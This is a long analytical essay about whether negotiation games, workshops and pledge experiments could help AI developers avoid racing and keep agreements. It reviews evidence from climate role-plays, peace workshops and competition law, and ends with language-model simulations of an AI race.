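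Judging a person correctly may also not be enough to judge a company. Sauermann and Glassmann (2014) point out that most laboratory experiments study individuals, while the actors in many real dilemmas are groups, such as cabinets and parliamentary committees. A chief executive may make a sincere promise and then be overruled by the board or replaced. But students in experiments usually never meet again, whereas developers' leaders will deal with each other for years and have reputations to protect. The size of the effect among students is therefore a weak guide to its size among developers, though its direction is probably the same.

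*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a game in which players had to invest enough together to avoid a shared loss. Groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Cooperative players coped better when investments were falling short and were less likely to give up as failure came closer, but genuine free riders did not change their behaviour. The paper suggests that climate negotiators may achieve more by building on existing goodwill than by trying to persuade sceptics. An organiser could follow that advice by inviting the developers most inclined to cooperate, but whether developers race may depend on one who did not attend.

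### Pledges that nobody enforces

Many of AI companies' promises are voluntary, so experiments on non-binding pledges are especially relevant. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, ran one with 240 students at the University of Magdeburg, in anonymous groups of six. Each student had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If a group collected at least €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, there was a 50 per cent chance that they would all lose everything.

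A computer chose each player's contributions for the first three rounds. In half of the groups, it took €2 a round from everyone. In the others, it took €4 a round from three "poor" players and nothing from three "rich" ones, to imitate countries that had grown wealthy by polluting. In half of the groups of each kind, players could also announce, after the third and seventh rounds, how much they planned to give. Everyone knew that these pledges were not binding.

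The table shows how many groups reached the target:

| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal start | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Of the 20 groups with pledges, 13 succeeded, compared with 7 of the 20 without them. If pledges made no difference, the groups with pledges would still have a lead at least this big about 6 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that communication increased success dramatically, which is more confidence than so few groups can justify. The result is more believable because it agrees with the much larger body of research on communication.

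On average, players kept their word. After the second pledge, groups with an equal start promised €29.60 for the last three rounds and gave €30. Groups with an unequal start promised €32.60 and gave €31.80. Players whose contributions stayed close to their pledges were more likely to be in a successful group.

This looks very different from Intelligence Rising, where teams often broke agreements. The rules probably explain much of the difference. Tavoni and colleagues showed every player's contribution to the whole group after each round, so nobody could cheat in secret, and they gave no prize for finishing ahead of the others. A student who broke a pledge saved a few euros and put the rest at risk, while a team that breaks a treaty in Intelligence Rising may win the game. The experiment suggests that people keep voluntary pledges when everyone can see what they do and they have little to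 gain by cheating. Developers' pledges to slow down don't meet either condition very well.

The students still needed a lot of trust. Barrett's *Avoiding disastrous climate change is possible but not inevitable*, a commentary published with the study, simplifies the equal-start game to a choice between giving another €14 and giving nothing. A player who gives nothing can expect €17. One who gives €14 keeps €20 if all five others do the same, but can expect only €10 if any of them does not. Giving is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all five others will give is above 70 per cent. If the others decide independently, a player has to be about 93 per cent sure that each will give. Six developers would need similar confidence in one another to keep an agreement that fails if any of them leaves.

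Barrett also compares the study with an earlier one by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, which used the same €40 and the same target but let students choose freely from the first round. At a 50 per cent risk of disaster, only 1 group in 10 succeeded, compared with 5 in 10 for Tavoni's equal groups without pledges. Barrett attributes the difference to the compulsory contributions in Tavoni's game, which made success more attractive compared with giving up and set a precedent that players followed. If he is right, developers who have already taken a small joint step could find it easier to agree on the next one. Even when Milinski's students faced a 90 per cent risk, only half of the groups avoided disaster. Barrett is confident that communication would have helped these groups much more than it helped Tavoni's, but he cites no test of this.

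In the unequal groups, success was linked to early giving by the rich players. In the fourth round, the first in which players could choose, rich players gave €3.17 on average in successful groups and €2.06 in failing ones. The early gifts need not have caused the success, since generous players may simply have ended up in cooperative groups. Players' views of fairness also tended to suit their own interests. After the game, 90 per cent of the poor but only 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should contribute more. A developer with a long lead is like the rich players, because it has the most to give up and may sincerely believe that equal sacrifices are fair.

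Tavoni and colleagues advise caution in applying their results to climate policy, and the same caution is needed for AI. Students in this game risked tens of euros of someone else's money. The comparison between groups with and without pledges is more useful than the success rates themselves, because both kinds of group had the same stakes.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Tavoni's students all knew that €120 would keep them safe. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studied players who did not know exactly where the danger threshold was. These players pledged a lot but contributed too little.

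Other researchers have found much the same. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews such experiments and reports that groups coordinate well when they know the threshold, and that their proposals, pledges and contributions match closely. When they do not know it, coordination collapses and catastrophe is "all but guaranteed". Players then pledge less than they proposed and give less than they pledged. They still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

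An invented example shows why uncertainty about the threshold does so much damage to cooperation. Suppose six players will each lose €40 in a disaster unless the group contributes enough to prevent it. If everyone knows that the group needs exactly €120 and the others have given €100, a player can avoid the €40 loss by adding the last €20. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between €60 and €180. Within that range, each extra euro lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 120, which is worth about 33 cents to the player who gives it and €2 to the group. A selfish player keeps the euro, although everyone would be better off if all six gave. Uncertainty has turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which trusting the others to give no longer gives a selfish player a reason to contribute.

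In this example, uncertainty does no harm if the possible thresholds cover a range of less than €40. With a range of €30, each extra euro would be worth €1.33 to the giver, so giving would pay again. Barrett and Dannenberg derive a similar dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and test it in the laboratory. They report that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty near the line, as they had predicted.

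Nobody knows what level of AI capability would be dangerous or how much safety work would be enough, and experts disagree widely. This uncertainty is probably large enough to hinder cooperation among developers. A scientific advance that narrowed the range of estimates could do more for cooperation than friendlier relations between the companies.

The finding also affects how organisers should interpret their own games. If a facilitator tells players exactly how much safety research will prevent a disaster, the game has a known threshold, and agreement will look easier than it is. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, more safety research only improves a team's odds on the final roll, so each bit of effort lowers the risk slightly, much as it does when the threshold is uncertain. This may be another reason its players so rarely agreed to slow down.

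Players could set their own threshold, for example by agreeing that everyone will pause when any system reaches a certain score on a test. That would make clear what each player had promised. But crossing an agreed threshold does not bring on a disaster the way crossing a natural one does, so the agreement would still need a penalty.

Students are better stand-ins for developers here than in the race between strangers, because their failure to contribute follows from incentives that a profit-seeking company would also face. However, companies might be able to change the game by signing contracts or asking a government for rules, which the anonymous students could not do.

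### Role-play as a method of prediction

If a role-play accurately showed how rivals would respond to an offer, negotiators could use it to find offers that would work. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, tested the accuracy of role-play on six real disputes. They included a pay dispute between nurses and their managers, an argument over how American football clubs should share revenue with their players, and an investment decision at British Steel. Green chose disputes that participants were unlikely to recognise.

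Some students read a description of a conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list. Game theorists did the same, using their expertise. Other students acted out the conflict in the roles of the people involved, and Green counted the decision they reached as their forecast. A forecast was correct if it matched the real parties' decision.

Because some critics might suspect that these disputes did not suit game theory, Green added three conflicts of the types that game theory experts preferred. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) gives results for eight conflicts, five of them from the earlier research, so the second column below is only partly a new test.

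| Share of correct forecasts | Six conflicts (2002) | Eight conflicts (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 28% | 32% |
| Game theorists | 37% | 31% |
| Role-play | 64% | 62% |

In the first study, game theorists did better than the students' unaided judgement only because of one conflict in which the parties did not interact. *Role Play Works* reports that for the other five conflicts, the game theorists were right 28 per cent of the time and the students 27 per cent, while role-play was right 61 per cent.

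In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong argued that biases in the first study's design favoured game theory, so the true advantage of role-play was probably even larger. Role-play improved accuracy in five of the six conflicts, and he wrote that forecasting studies seldom find such large gains. His support carries less weight because four of the six conflicts came from his own earlier research.

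A more serious weakness is the small number of conflicts. The first study has 158 role-play forecasts, but they all concern the same six disputes, so they provide little evidence of how well role-play would forecast others. The descriptions could also have helped the role-players, because someone who knows how a dispute ended may unintentionally steer players towards that ending. Green wrote the British Steel description from a television documentary about the decision. The football description avoids this problem because Armstrong based it on magazine articles from before the negotiations began.

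Role-play also used more people, with almost six participants for every forecast, while each game theorist made several forecasts. Groups might forecast better than individuals even without acting anything out. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, partly answers this concern, since it found no sign that collaboration affected accuracy. It also tested structured analogies, in which forecasters look for similar past conflicts. These forecasts were right 45 per cent of the time, so role-play still did better than a cheaper method that also makes people think harder.

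Students were good stand-ins for real decision-makers in these tests, often making the same choice as people who had run a steel company or owned a football club. According to the thesis, expertise did not appear to affect the accuracy of forecasts, although experts had expected it to. Susskind may still be right to doubt that governments will take much notice of results from students, since governments can ignore a forecast even if it is accurate.

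The 62 per cent figure does not apply to a whole AI game. Green's participants forecast one decision in an existing dispute between a few parties, choosing from a short list of options. A game about an AI race involves a long series of decisions about technology that nobody has built. If each of five decisions independently had a 62 per cent chance of being right, all five would be right only 9 per cent of the time. Role-play could be more useful for forecasting a single decision that is coming soon, such as whether one developer would match another's offer to admit outside evaluators. Organisers could check such a forecast within months.

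Playing a role can also distort a player's judgement. Green describes an experiment in which Linda Babcock and colleagues asked people to estimate a fair settlement of a legal dispute. Before reading the case, half learned that they would represent the complainant and half the defendant. Both groups read the same material, but each group's estimate favoured its own side. This bias may make a simulation's forecast more accurate, because real parties share it. It may also make agreement harder, since a developer's employee who plays their own company could leave more convinced of its case. Giving people roles far from their own, as the organisers of Dirty Stuff usually did, would at least bias them towards a different party.

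Even an accurate role-play may not change what its players do. Contact Energy, an electricity company in New Zealand, wanted to know how its competitors would behave after the government split up the rest of the state generator in 1999. Its executives played the managers of the rival companies in a series of trading simulations. The simulated behaviour differed so much from what they believed would and should happen that they ignored it. One of the company's managers later told Green that the role-play had "already foretold the future" and that the company had suffered for ignoring it.

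## Negotiation simulations and workshops in climate policy and peacemaking

Contact Energy's executives played through a simulation that accurately depicted their future and did not change their minds. Climate educators and peace researchers have studied for decades whether simulations usually change players' minds. They have surveyed thousands of people, and some of their participants were real adversaries. But they have mostly measured what people know, feel and intend, rather than whether rivals go on to make agreements and keep them.

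### World Climate

World Climate is a mock United Nations climate conference. Sterman, Franck and colleagues (2015) argue in *World Climate* that even if governments agreed on a binding treaty, many countries could not ratify it because too few of their citizens supported cutting emissions. The designers therefore wanted to reach citizens, teachers and local leaders as well as policymakers. Between August 2015 and May 2018, more than 42,000 people in 77 countries played.

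A session takes two to three hours and works best with 8 to 50 people, according to Climate Interactive's *World Climate Simulation*, a page by the organisation that distributes the game. Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, describe the steps:

1. Players join one of six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed nations or other developing nations. Each delegation reads a two-page briefing on its emissions, its public opinion and its negotiating goals.
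2. The facilitator, acting as a UN leader, explains what will happen if emissions continue on their present course, and asks for an agreement that keeps warming well below 2 °C.
3. Each delegation chooses the year in which its emissions will stop growing, the year in which they will start to fall, and how fast. It also decides how far to protect or plant forests, and how much money to give to, or ask from, a UN climate fund.
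4. After bargaining face to face, every delegation announces its pledge in a short speech.
5. The facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, a climate model that runs on a laptop and shows the expected warming in about a second.
6. The delegations negotiate again, once or twice more, and then hold a debrief.

In the researchers' experience, the first pledges always fall short. They often resemble what governments promised under the Paris Agreement, which would lead to about 3.3 °C of warming by 2100. Many players are puzzled that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere keeps rising after they have cut emissions. The facilitator then compares the atmosphere to a bathtub, whose level rises as long as more water runs in than drains out. Emissions were about twice what oceans and plants removed, so carbon dioxide would keep rising even if emissions fell by a quarter.

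C-ROADS, the climate model used in World Climate, closely reproduces climate records since 1850, and players who distrust its assumptions can change them and see the effect. The AI games have no comparable model, so the facilitator's opinions matter much less in World Climate than in Intelligence Rising. However, C-ROADS calculates warming as if every delegation will keep its pledges until the end of the century, and delegations have no opportunity to cheat during the session, so players practise making an agreement without having to keep it.

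### What World Climate changed

Rooney-Varga and her colleagues surveyed players in 39 sessions in eight countries between 2015 and 2017. The 2,042 participants ranged from schoolchildren of 11 to people over 75, but only 42 per cent gave usable answers to both surveys. The table gives their average answers. Urgency combines feelings such as worry, fear and anger. Intent covers reducing one's own emissions, talking about climate change and taking political action. The effect size is the change divided by the spread of people's answers.

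| | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that people are causing climate change | 74% | 85% | 0.27 |
| Understood how carbon dioxide builds up | 33% | 50% | 0.35 |
| Knowledge of impacts (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Urgency (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intent to act (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

These are small gains. If urgency follows a bell curve, an effect size of 0.38 means that the average player felt more urgency after the game than about 65 per cent of players had felt before it. Players' understanding of carbon dioxide improved most visibly, but half of them still got it wrong after the session, even though the facilitator had usually explained it.

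The change in urgency differed greatly between players. The average rose from 0.59 to 0.69 among the third who began with the least urgency, but went from 0.88 to 0.87 among the third who began with the most, a change that chance could easily explain. Rooney-Varga and colleagues point out that people who are already alarmed have little room to become more so. Part of this difference would appear even if the game had no effect, because people who give an unusually low answer on one survey tend to give a more typical one on the next. But that tendency cannot account for the rise in the overall average.

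Players whose sense of urgency and hope rose most also reported the largest rise in their intent to act, while those who had learned more facts did not. The researchers take this as evidence that emotion motivates people more than information does. They may be right, but someone who leaves a session in high spirits could also give more positive answers to every question about feelings and plans. Organisers of AI games might still hesitate to spend the first hour on a lecture.

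World Climate also reached people whose politics made them sceptical. Before playing, the roughly 160 Americans in the survey who opposed government regulation of markets felt less urgency than those who favoured it (0.70 against 0.76). Afterwards the gap narrowed to 0.77 against 0.80. *Building Consensus for Ambitious Climate Action through the World Climate Simulation* (Rooney-Varga, Hensel and colleagues, 2021), a study of 2,080 US participants, found larger gains among people who valued individual freedom, competition and clear hierarchies than among those who valued equality and community. The first group's values also moved towards the second's. A few hours of play seems unlikely to change someone's world view much, and again some of the movement may only be extreme answers returning towards the average.

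The 2018 study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the role-play from the effects of the slides or the survey. Members of the project team ran 29 of the 39 sessions. The study analysed only survey answers, so it does not show whether sessions that reached a good agreement changed their players more than sessions that failed.

The researchers named follow-through as an important question for future work, and a newer study examines it. Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action*, followed 1,246 participants in a related game, the Climate Action Simulation. Gains in knowledge and engagement lasted for six months, and participants reported taking real-life action. Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025) says that many participants attributed these actions to the simulation.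 That claim calls for some caution, because the organisation's executive director is one of the researchers and people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. Still, the persistence of the gains over six months suggests that players don't quickly forget what they learned.

Actions such as insulating a house do not require anyone else to cooperate. Unlike a developer that delays a release, someone who insulates a house loses nothing if others fail to do the same.

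*Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour*, another recent experiment, compared a choose-your-own-story climate game with a placebo game in Britain. About 72 per cent of the climate game's players said they had imagined their future selves, compared with 49 per cent of the placebo game's players. They also felt more empathic concern, but were more helpless and anxious. Each person played alone through a story without bargaining with anyone, so the results don't bear directly on cooperation. Organisers of AI games could still use a placebo game for comparison.

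### When the players share a real decision

In World Climate, students and volunteers play the part of governments. Susskind, who is sceptical of such stand-ins, has also worked with people who have to make the real decision together. *Role-play Simulations for Climate Change Adaptation Education and Engagement* (Rumore, Schenk and Susskind, 2016) reports on a two-year project in four coastal New England communities that needed to prepare for storms and rising seas.

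Project staff interviewed local people, then wrote a separate game for each community based on its climate projections and political tensions. In the game for Wells, Maine, players took roles in Launton, a fictional beach town that intense storms have hit repeatedly. Launton's officials are short of money and public support, and nobody knows how bad the flooding will become.

Between 110 and 170 people took part in each community, with officials and residents in the same workshops. The researchers surveyed 510 participants before and after play and interviewed 140 of them four to six weeks later. On average, players became more concerned about local climate risks and more convinced that their town should act. Both changes were statistically significant, though they could still be small. The effect was greatest among people who had known or worried least before playing. Many interviewees said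 the game had made them see climate change as a local problem.

The same researchers ran a game for 76 transport planners, decision-makers and others in Rotterdam, Singapore and Boston. Players had to decide whether to revise the plans for a new highway when the climate risks were serious but uncertain. Here, too, participants reported greater awareness of the risks afterwards.

Rumore and colleagues conclude that role-plays make communities readier to adapt and can help bring about action as part of a broader programme. The surveys support the claim about readiness better than the claim about action. The University of Utah describes the New England project as a partnership between an MIT group, a mediation institute and the towns themselves, so each town received expert attention as well as the role-play. If a town later raised its sea wall, the interviews and projections might have contributed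 as much to that decision as the role-play did.

Adapting to climate change is also an easier problem than a race. A town that builds a sea wall keeps most of the benefit, whatever other towns do. Its residents may argue over who should pay, but they all face the same storm. The officials could apply what they had learned directly to decisions the town had to make anyway, as the parties who played Dirty Stuff did.

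*The mercury game* (Stokes and Selin, 2014) describes a simulation, based on the UN talks about mercury pollution between 2003 and 2009, in which players argue over the evidence. Eleven players represent eight countries or regional groups, a campaign group, the coal industry and a scientific body. They have three hours to decide whether mercury is a global problem that needs a binding treaty, and whether future talks should cover air pollution, products and small-scale gold mining.

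Every player gets the same 20-page scientific assessment. The industry's scientist casts doubt on it, the campaigner demands sweeping action at once, and the scientific body explains the findings without taking sides. The players have to judge whom to believe. Stokes and Selin surveyed students in university classrooms across North America before and after they played. They report that science students learned how politics and economics affect negotiations, while policy students learned how scientific uncertainty affects decisions. Scientists and negotiators from the real talks have also played the game, but the evaluation covered only students. Evaluations of Model UN, in which students play diplomats, also focus on what students learn. *Learning from failure* lists critical thinking, communication and deep learning among the benefits they document.

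Stokes and Selin attended several rounds of the UN talks to learn the countries' positions, then compared all the roles and issues to check that players would have room for a deal. This makes sense for a classroom, where students learn little from a hopeless negotiation. An agreement in such a game therefore shows that players can find a deal when the roles and issues leave room for one. For AI developers, the hard question is whether there is any deal they would all prefer to racing.

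The format would suit AI because developers and governments also disagree about what the evidence shows. Players could argue over the same risk assessment and say which test result would persuade them to stop.

### Kelman's workshops and the Oslo agreement

Herbert Kelman's problem-solving workshops brought real adversaries together. *In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman*, an interview by Harvard's Weatherhead Center, to which he belonged, says that he held workshops and related activities for more than four decades, mainly on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Influential people from both sides met privately and discussed each side's needs and fears before they looked for solutions.

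The participants had no authority to commit anyone. Rouhana, following an earlier definition, describes them as unofficial representatives and says that an impartial team of social scientists ran the discussion. Kelman and Cohen explain that an academic setting gave the participants different norms from those of the conflict. People at a university expect to analyse a problem rather than defend their side, as they would at a press conference. The organisers could contribute ideas from research, or comment on what participants had said or how the group was behaving. For example, an organiser might point out that one side had heard a threat in a remark the other had meant as reassurance.

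In 1993, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed the Oslo agreement, in which they recognised each other for the first time. According to the Weatherhead Center, many people credit Kelman with helping to plant the seeds of the agreement more than two decades earlier. Demirdöğen, in *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution*, claims that the workshops were especially influential in the period before formal negotiations. Kelman made his own case in *Contributions of an unofficial conflict resolution effort to the Israeli-Palestinian breakthrough* (1995).

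The workshops could plausibly have helped in several ways. A person who has spent days listening to the other side may later advise a minister or join a delegation. Ideas from a private meeting can circulate for years before a government finds them useful. Participants can also tell their own side that some people on the other side are willing to talk, which matters greatly when leaders are deciding whether to negotiate.

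Proving that the workshops contributed to the Oslo agreement is much harder, because nobody can observe the same two decades without them. The people who accepted Kelman's invitations were probably more open to compromise than their neighbours and might have ended up in peace talks anyway. Many others were also trying to help. Kriesberg (2001), in *Mediation and the Transformation of the Israeli–Palestinian Conflict*, examines the contributions of several kinds of mediators at different stages of the conflict during the 1990s. The Palestinian uprising, the end of the Cold War and the Gulf War had also changed what both sides stood to gain from a settlement. Confidentiality makes the problem worse, because participants can often say least about the meetings they found most useful.

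I think the workshops probably contributed something, since they worked for so long with people close to power, but nobody can say how much. The agreement also held badly. Kriesberg was already describing severe disruptions and reversals in 2001, and the sides never reached the final settlement that was supposed to follow Oslo. A workshop organiser can hardly be blamed for that, but even a generous account of Kelman's influence covers the steps up to an agreement and includes little about keeping it.

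Because Kelman's participants spoke as themselves, his record supports long private conversation between adversaries, and only indirectly supports putting them in roles.

### Sri Lanka, with comparison groups

Researchers can learn more about cause and effect from workshops for ordinary citizens, because they can compare participants with similar people who did not attend. *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) reports on a four-day workshop in Sri Lanka that brought together people from ethnic groups divided by a long civil war. Even a year later, participants showed more empathy towards the other ethnicity than two control groups did. They also donated more to help children of the other group when researchers gave them the chance.

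This is better evidence than most of the climate studies provide. A year is long enough for the goodwill felt at the end of a workshop to fade, and a donation costs money, unlike a survey answer. However, the comparison depends on how well the groups were matched. If people who go to peace workshops are already kinder towards the other side, some of the difference was there before the workshop.

The donation also doesn't test the trust that developers in a race would need. A donor doesn't have to worry that a poor child will use the money against them, but a developer that slows down gives its rival a chance to take advantage. Someone can sympathize with the people at another company and still believe that its managers will cheat.

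A later report by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) used a randomised experiment and interviews to study reconciliation work in Sri Lanka. It finds that such work may have only a limited effect on preventing mass atrocities in the short term, though it lays the groundwork for reducing the risk in the longer term. The report adds that official reconciliation efforts need credible promises, so better feelings between communities were no substitute for institutions that people could rely on.

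### How far AI developers resemble these groups

Unlike the participants in Malhotra and Liyanage's study, leaders of AI companies did not grow up on opposite sides of a war. Many have worked together, and researchers often move between companies. A few leaders are bitter personal rivals, and a workshop might help them. But most probably understand each other's position quite well, because it is so similar to their own. They lack a reason to believe that a rival will slow down when slowing down is expensive, and this is probably a bigger problem than any lack of the empathy that the study measured.

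Many of these leaders, like Hassabis and Pachocki, are also already worried. They resemble the World Climate players who began with the most urgency and gained nothing on average. An exercise that makes the danger vivid has more to offer investors, board members and officials who think the danger is small, especially those in the companies and countries that are ahead, as the Plan A and Optimal China sessions suggested.

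Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and their chief executives could all meet in one room. Participants in Kelman's workshops had to go home and persuade their governments, but a chief executive can order a delay the next morning, subject to the board and investors. The small number of companies also makes each absence more serious. World Climate can group nearly every country into six delegations, but nobody can represent an AI company that refuses to come.

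Secrecy is a greater obstacle among AI developers than in climate policy. Delegations in World Climate announce their pledges to the whole room, and real governments publish figures on their emissions, but a developer can train a new model without its rivals knowing. Kelman's participants also had secrets, but they could discuss what their peoples needed and feared without revealing military plans. AI executives could similarly discuss what would make them feel safe enough to slow down, without disclosing how close they are to the next breakthrough.

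The older projects had more time than one for AI developers would have. Kelman's efforts began more than twenty years before Oslo, and the New England project took two years. An AI developer's position and staff may change within months, so a carefully researched game could be out of date by the time anyone plays it. Organisers who want to affect a real decision would need a simpler design that they can revise in days, and probably a set date for the players to meet for actual negotiations.

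The lack of an AI equivalent to C-ROADS may matter as much as any of these differences. Climate negotiators can argue about who should cut emissions while roughly agreeing on what emissions do. No model of AI risk can be checked against a record going back to 1850, as C-ROADS can. When a facilitator announces that a rushed system has escaped control, an executive who finds this far-fetched can dismiss it, and nobody can settle the argument by rerunning the calculations.

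### What competition law allows

Competing companies have less freedom to make agreements than governments cutting emissions or a town's residents building a wall. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat some of them, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without weighing the benefits. A pact to delay new AI models could look like a limit on output. The small number of leading developers would make regulators more suspicious, because a few dominant companies can restrict a market more easily than many small ones.

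Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous structures, but the court held that competitors could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies would make a similar claim if they agreed to slow down. European Union law is somewhat more flexible, since it can exempt an agreement whose benefits reach consumers, but the companies would have to show that the restriction was necessary.

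Even if rivals make no pact, a court may treat an exchange of release dates or prices as evidence of a secret agreement if they then behave alike. A role-play about invented companies reduces this risk but does not remove it, because an executive who plays a developer much like their own may reveal how their company would respond to a rival's launch. Organizers can reduce the risk further by giving people roles far from their own, having lawyers approve the agenda, and keeping a lawyer in the room.

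People in Kelman's field have dealt with legal barriers before. From 1986 until January 1993, Israeli law banned meetings with officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization, and unofficial meetings in academic settings were one of the few ways for influential people on both sides to talk. The ban ended when Israel's parliament repealed it. A government could likewise pass an exemption for safety agreements between AI developers, or impose the same delay on all developers so that they would not need to agree.

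Some subjects are already fairly safe for competitors to discuss. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. This is another reason why the subject of CISA's exercises was easier than a slowdown would be. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if the regulation would reduce competition. Developers could therefore use an exercise to work out a rule they would all accept, test it for loopholes by playing companies that want to evade it, and then propose it to lawmakers together.

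## Simulations with language models as players or mediators

Games with human players are slow and expensive to run. Intelligence Rising's designers needed almost four years to run 43 games, and the groups differed in so many ways that nobody could isolate the effect of one rule. With language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a researcher can run the same race hundreds of times, then change one rule and run it again to see its effect. Models can also play roles that are hard to fill, such as a rival who declined the invitation.

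Simulations with language models as players could show which rules make agreements hold, but only if the models behave enough like people. They can't show whether an exercise changes the people who take part, because models don't return to work at a company afterwards.

### A simulated race between four companies

In an open-source simulation released in 2026, four language models play the companies that built them: Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year. Each company has computing power, capital and influence, plus four values scored from 0 to 100: how far ahead it plans, how open it is, how much risk it accepts and how democratic it is. The designers asked a language model for the starting values, then adjusted some by hand. The United States and China also have resources and values but take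 no turns.

Each year a company can send the others a few hundred words of messages and take up to two actions, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can buy computing power, speed up the construction of infrastructure, invest, build influence, weaken a competitor, lobby its government, or publish a narrative that shifts somebody's values.

Panels of three models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) do the facilitator's job. One panel checks that each move is affordable and fits the company's values. Another scores how well the world is doing and how well each company has behaved, and a third adjusts the two countries' values. The designers first tried older models as judges, but those models struggled with the arithmetic.

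The team ran dozens of three-year games. News of a breakthrough in understanding AI systems made the companies more open, while a partial nationalisation made them hoard resources. The world scored higher in games where the companies used their messages. This fits research on people who can talk before a dilemma. It also fits a result by Madmoun and Lahlou that the designers cite, in which a simple message channel raised cooperation between models from 0 to 96.7 per cent.

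The scoring explains much of this. The companies accumulated resources when the designers gave resources more weight, and became more honest and restrained when the designers gave more weight to the judges' view of good behaviour. Claude consistently improved most over its starting position, which could be because it played better or because the judges, which include Claude, preferred how it plays. DeepSeek's model is the only player without a judge from its own family.

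The designers say that three turns are too few to show where such a race would settle, and that they need more runs before drawing statistical conclusions. The rules are a bigger obstacle to studying whether companies keep their promises. Players are always truthful about their actions, and none of the available actions is a safety commitment, so no company can make a binding promise or secretly break one. The designers hope to add deception and verifiable commitments.

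### Do models play like people?

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of language models with human experts. Forty-eight teams, made up of 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds, advised an American president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then simulated whole teams in the same crisis, with 80 games for each set-up.

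For 16 of the 21 possible actions, the researchers detected no difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were no closer to the experts. There were few human teams, so some differences may have gone undetected. The models simulated the discussions less well than the decisions. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony", even when the researchers told the models that the players had to argue their way to an agreement. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference either.

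All three models are now old. The most relevant recent comparison is *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes both researchers behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In that experiment, pairs of strangers played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* had seven models play the same game against copies of themselves, and compared 60 sequences of moves from each model with 340 from people.

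| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Simulated developers nearly always race when a Gemini model plays them and seldom race when GPT-5-nano does, so a researcher's conclusions would depend on the model chosen. GPT-5.4-nano's overall level of caution is close to the human average, but it plays differently from people. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move, the rival's previous move supplied 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, whose moves were hard to predict from anything. A simulation built on that model would be nearly useless for studying whether one developer's caution encourages another's.

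Claude Opus 5 rushed at almost every opportunity when the maximum risk of a setback was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent, which is close to the best strategy given the payoffs. People rushed only slightly less at the higher risk. A campaign to convince developers of the danger would therefore look completely successful in a simulation with Opus 5, but the human players knew the danger and mostly ignored it.

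People also vary more than the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the humans, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. They call these findings exploratory, and the results apply only to these models and instructions, but a study of a different game also found little variety in how models played.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used language models to recreate an experiment in which hundreds of people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tried nine models and kept the one whose average was closest to the human average, so some of its match with the human results comes from that selection. The chosen model, a version of Llama 4, reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the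 stable period that followed. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average and the simulated players in 29 per cent, but the simulated players differed much less from one another, with a standard deviation of 7 points compared with 17 for people.

This matters for agreements that need everyone's cooperation, because the least cooperative member decides whether they last. A simulation whose players all behave close to the average leaves out stubborn cheats and unusually generous partners. Making a fifth of the simulated players choose at random restored some of the variety, but Llama 4 still reacted to its neighbours' moves differently from people.

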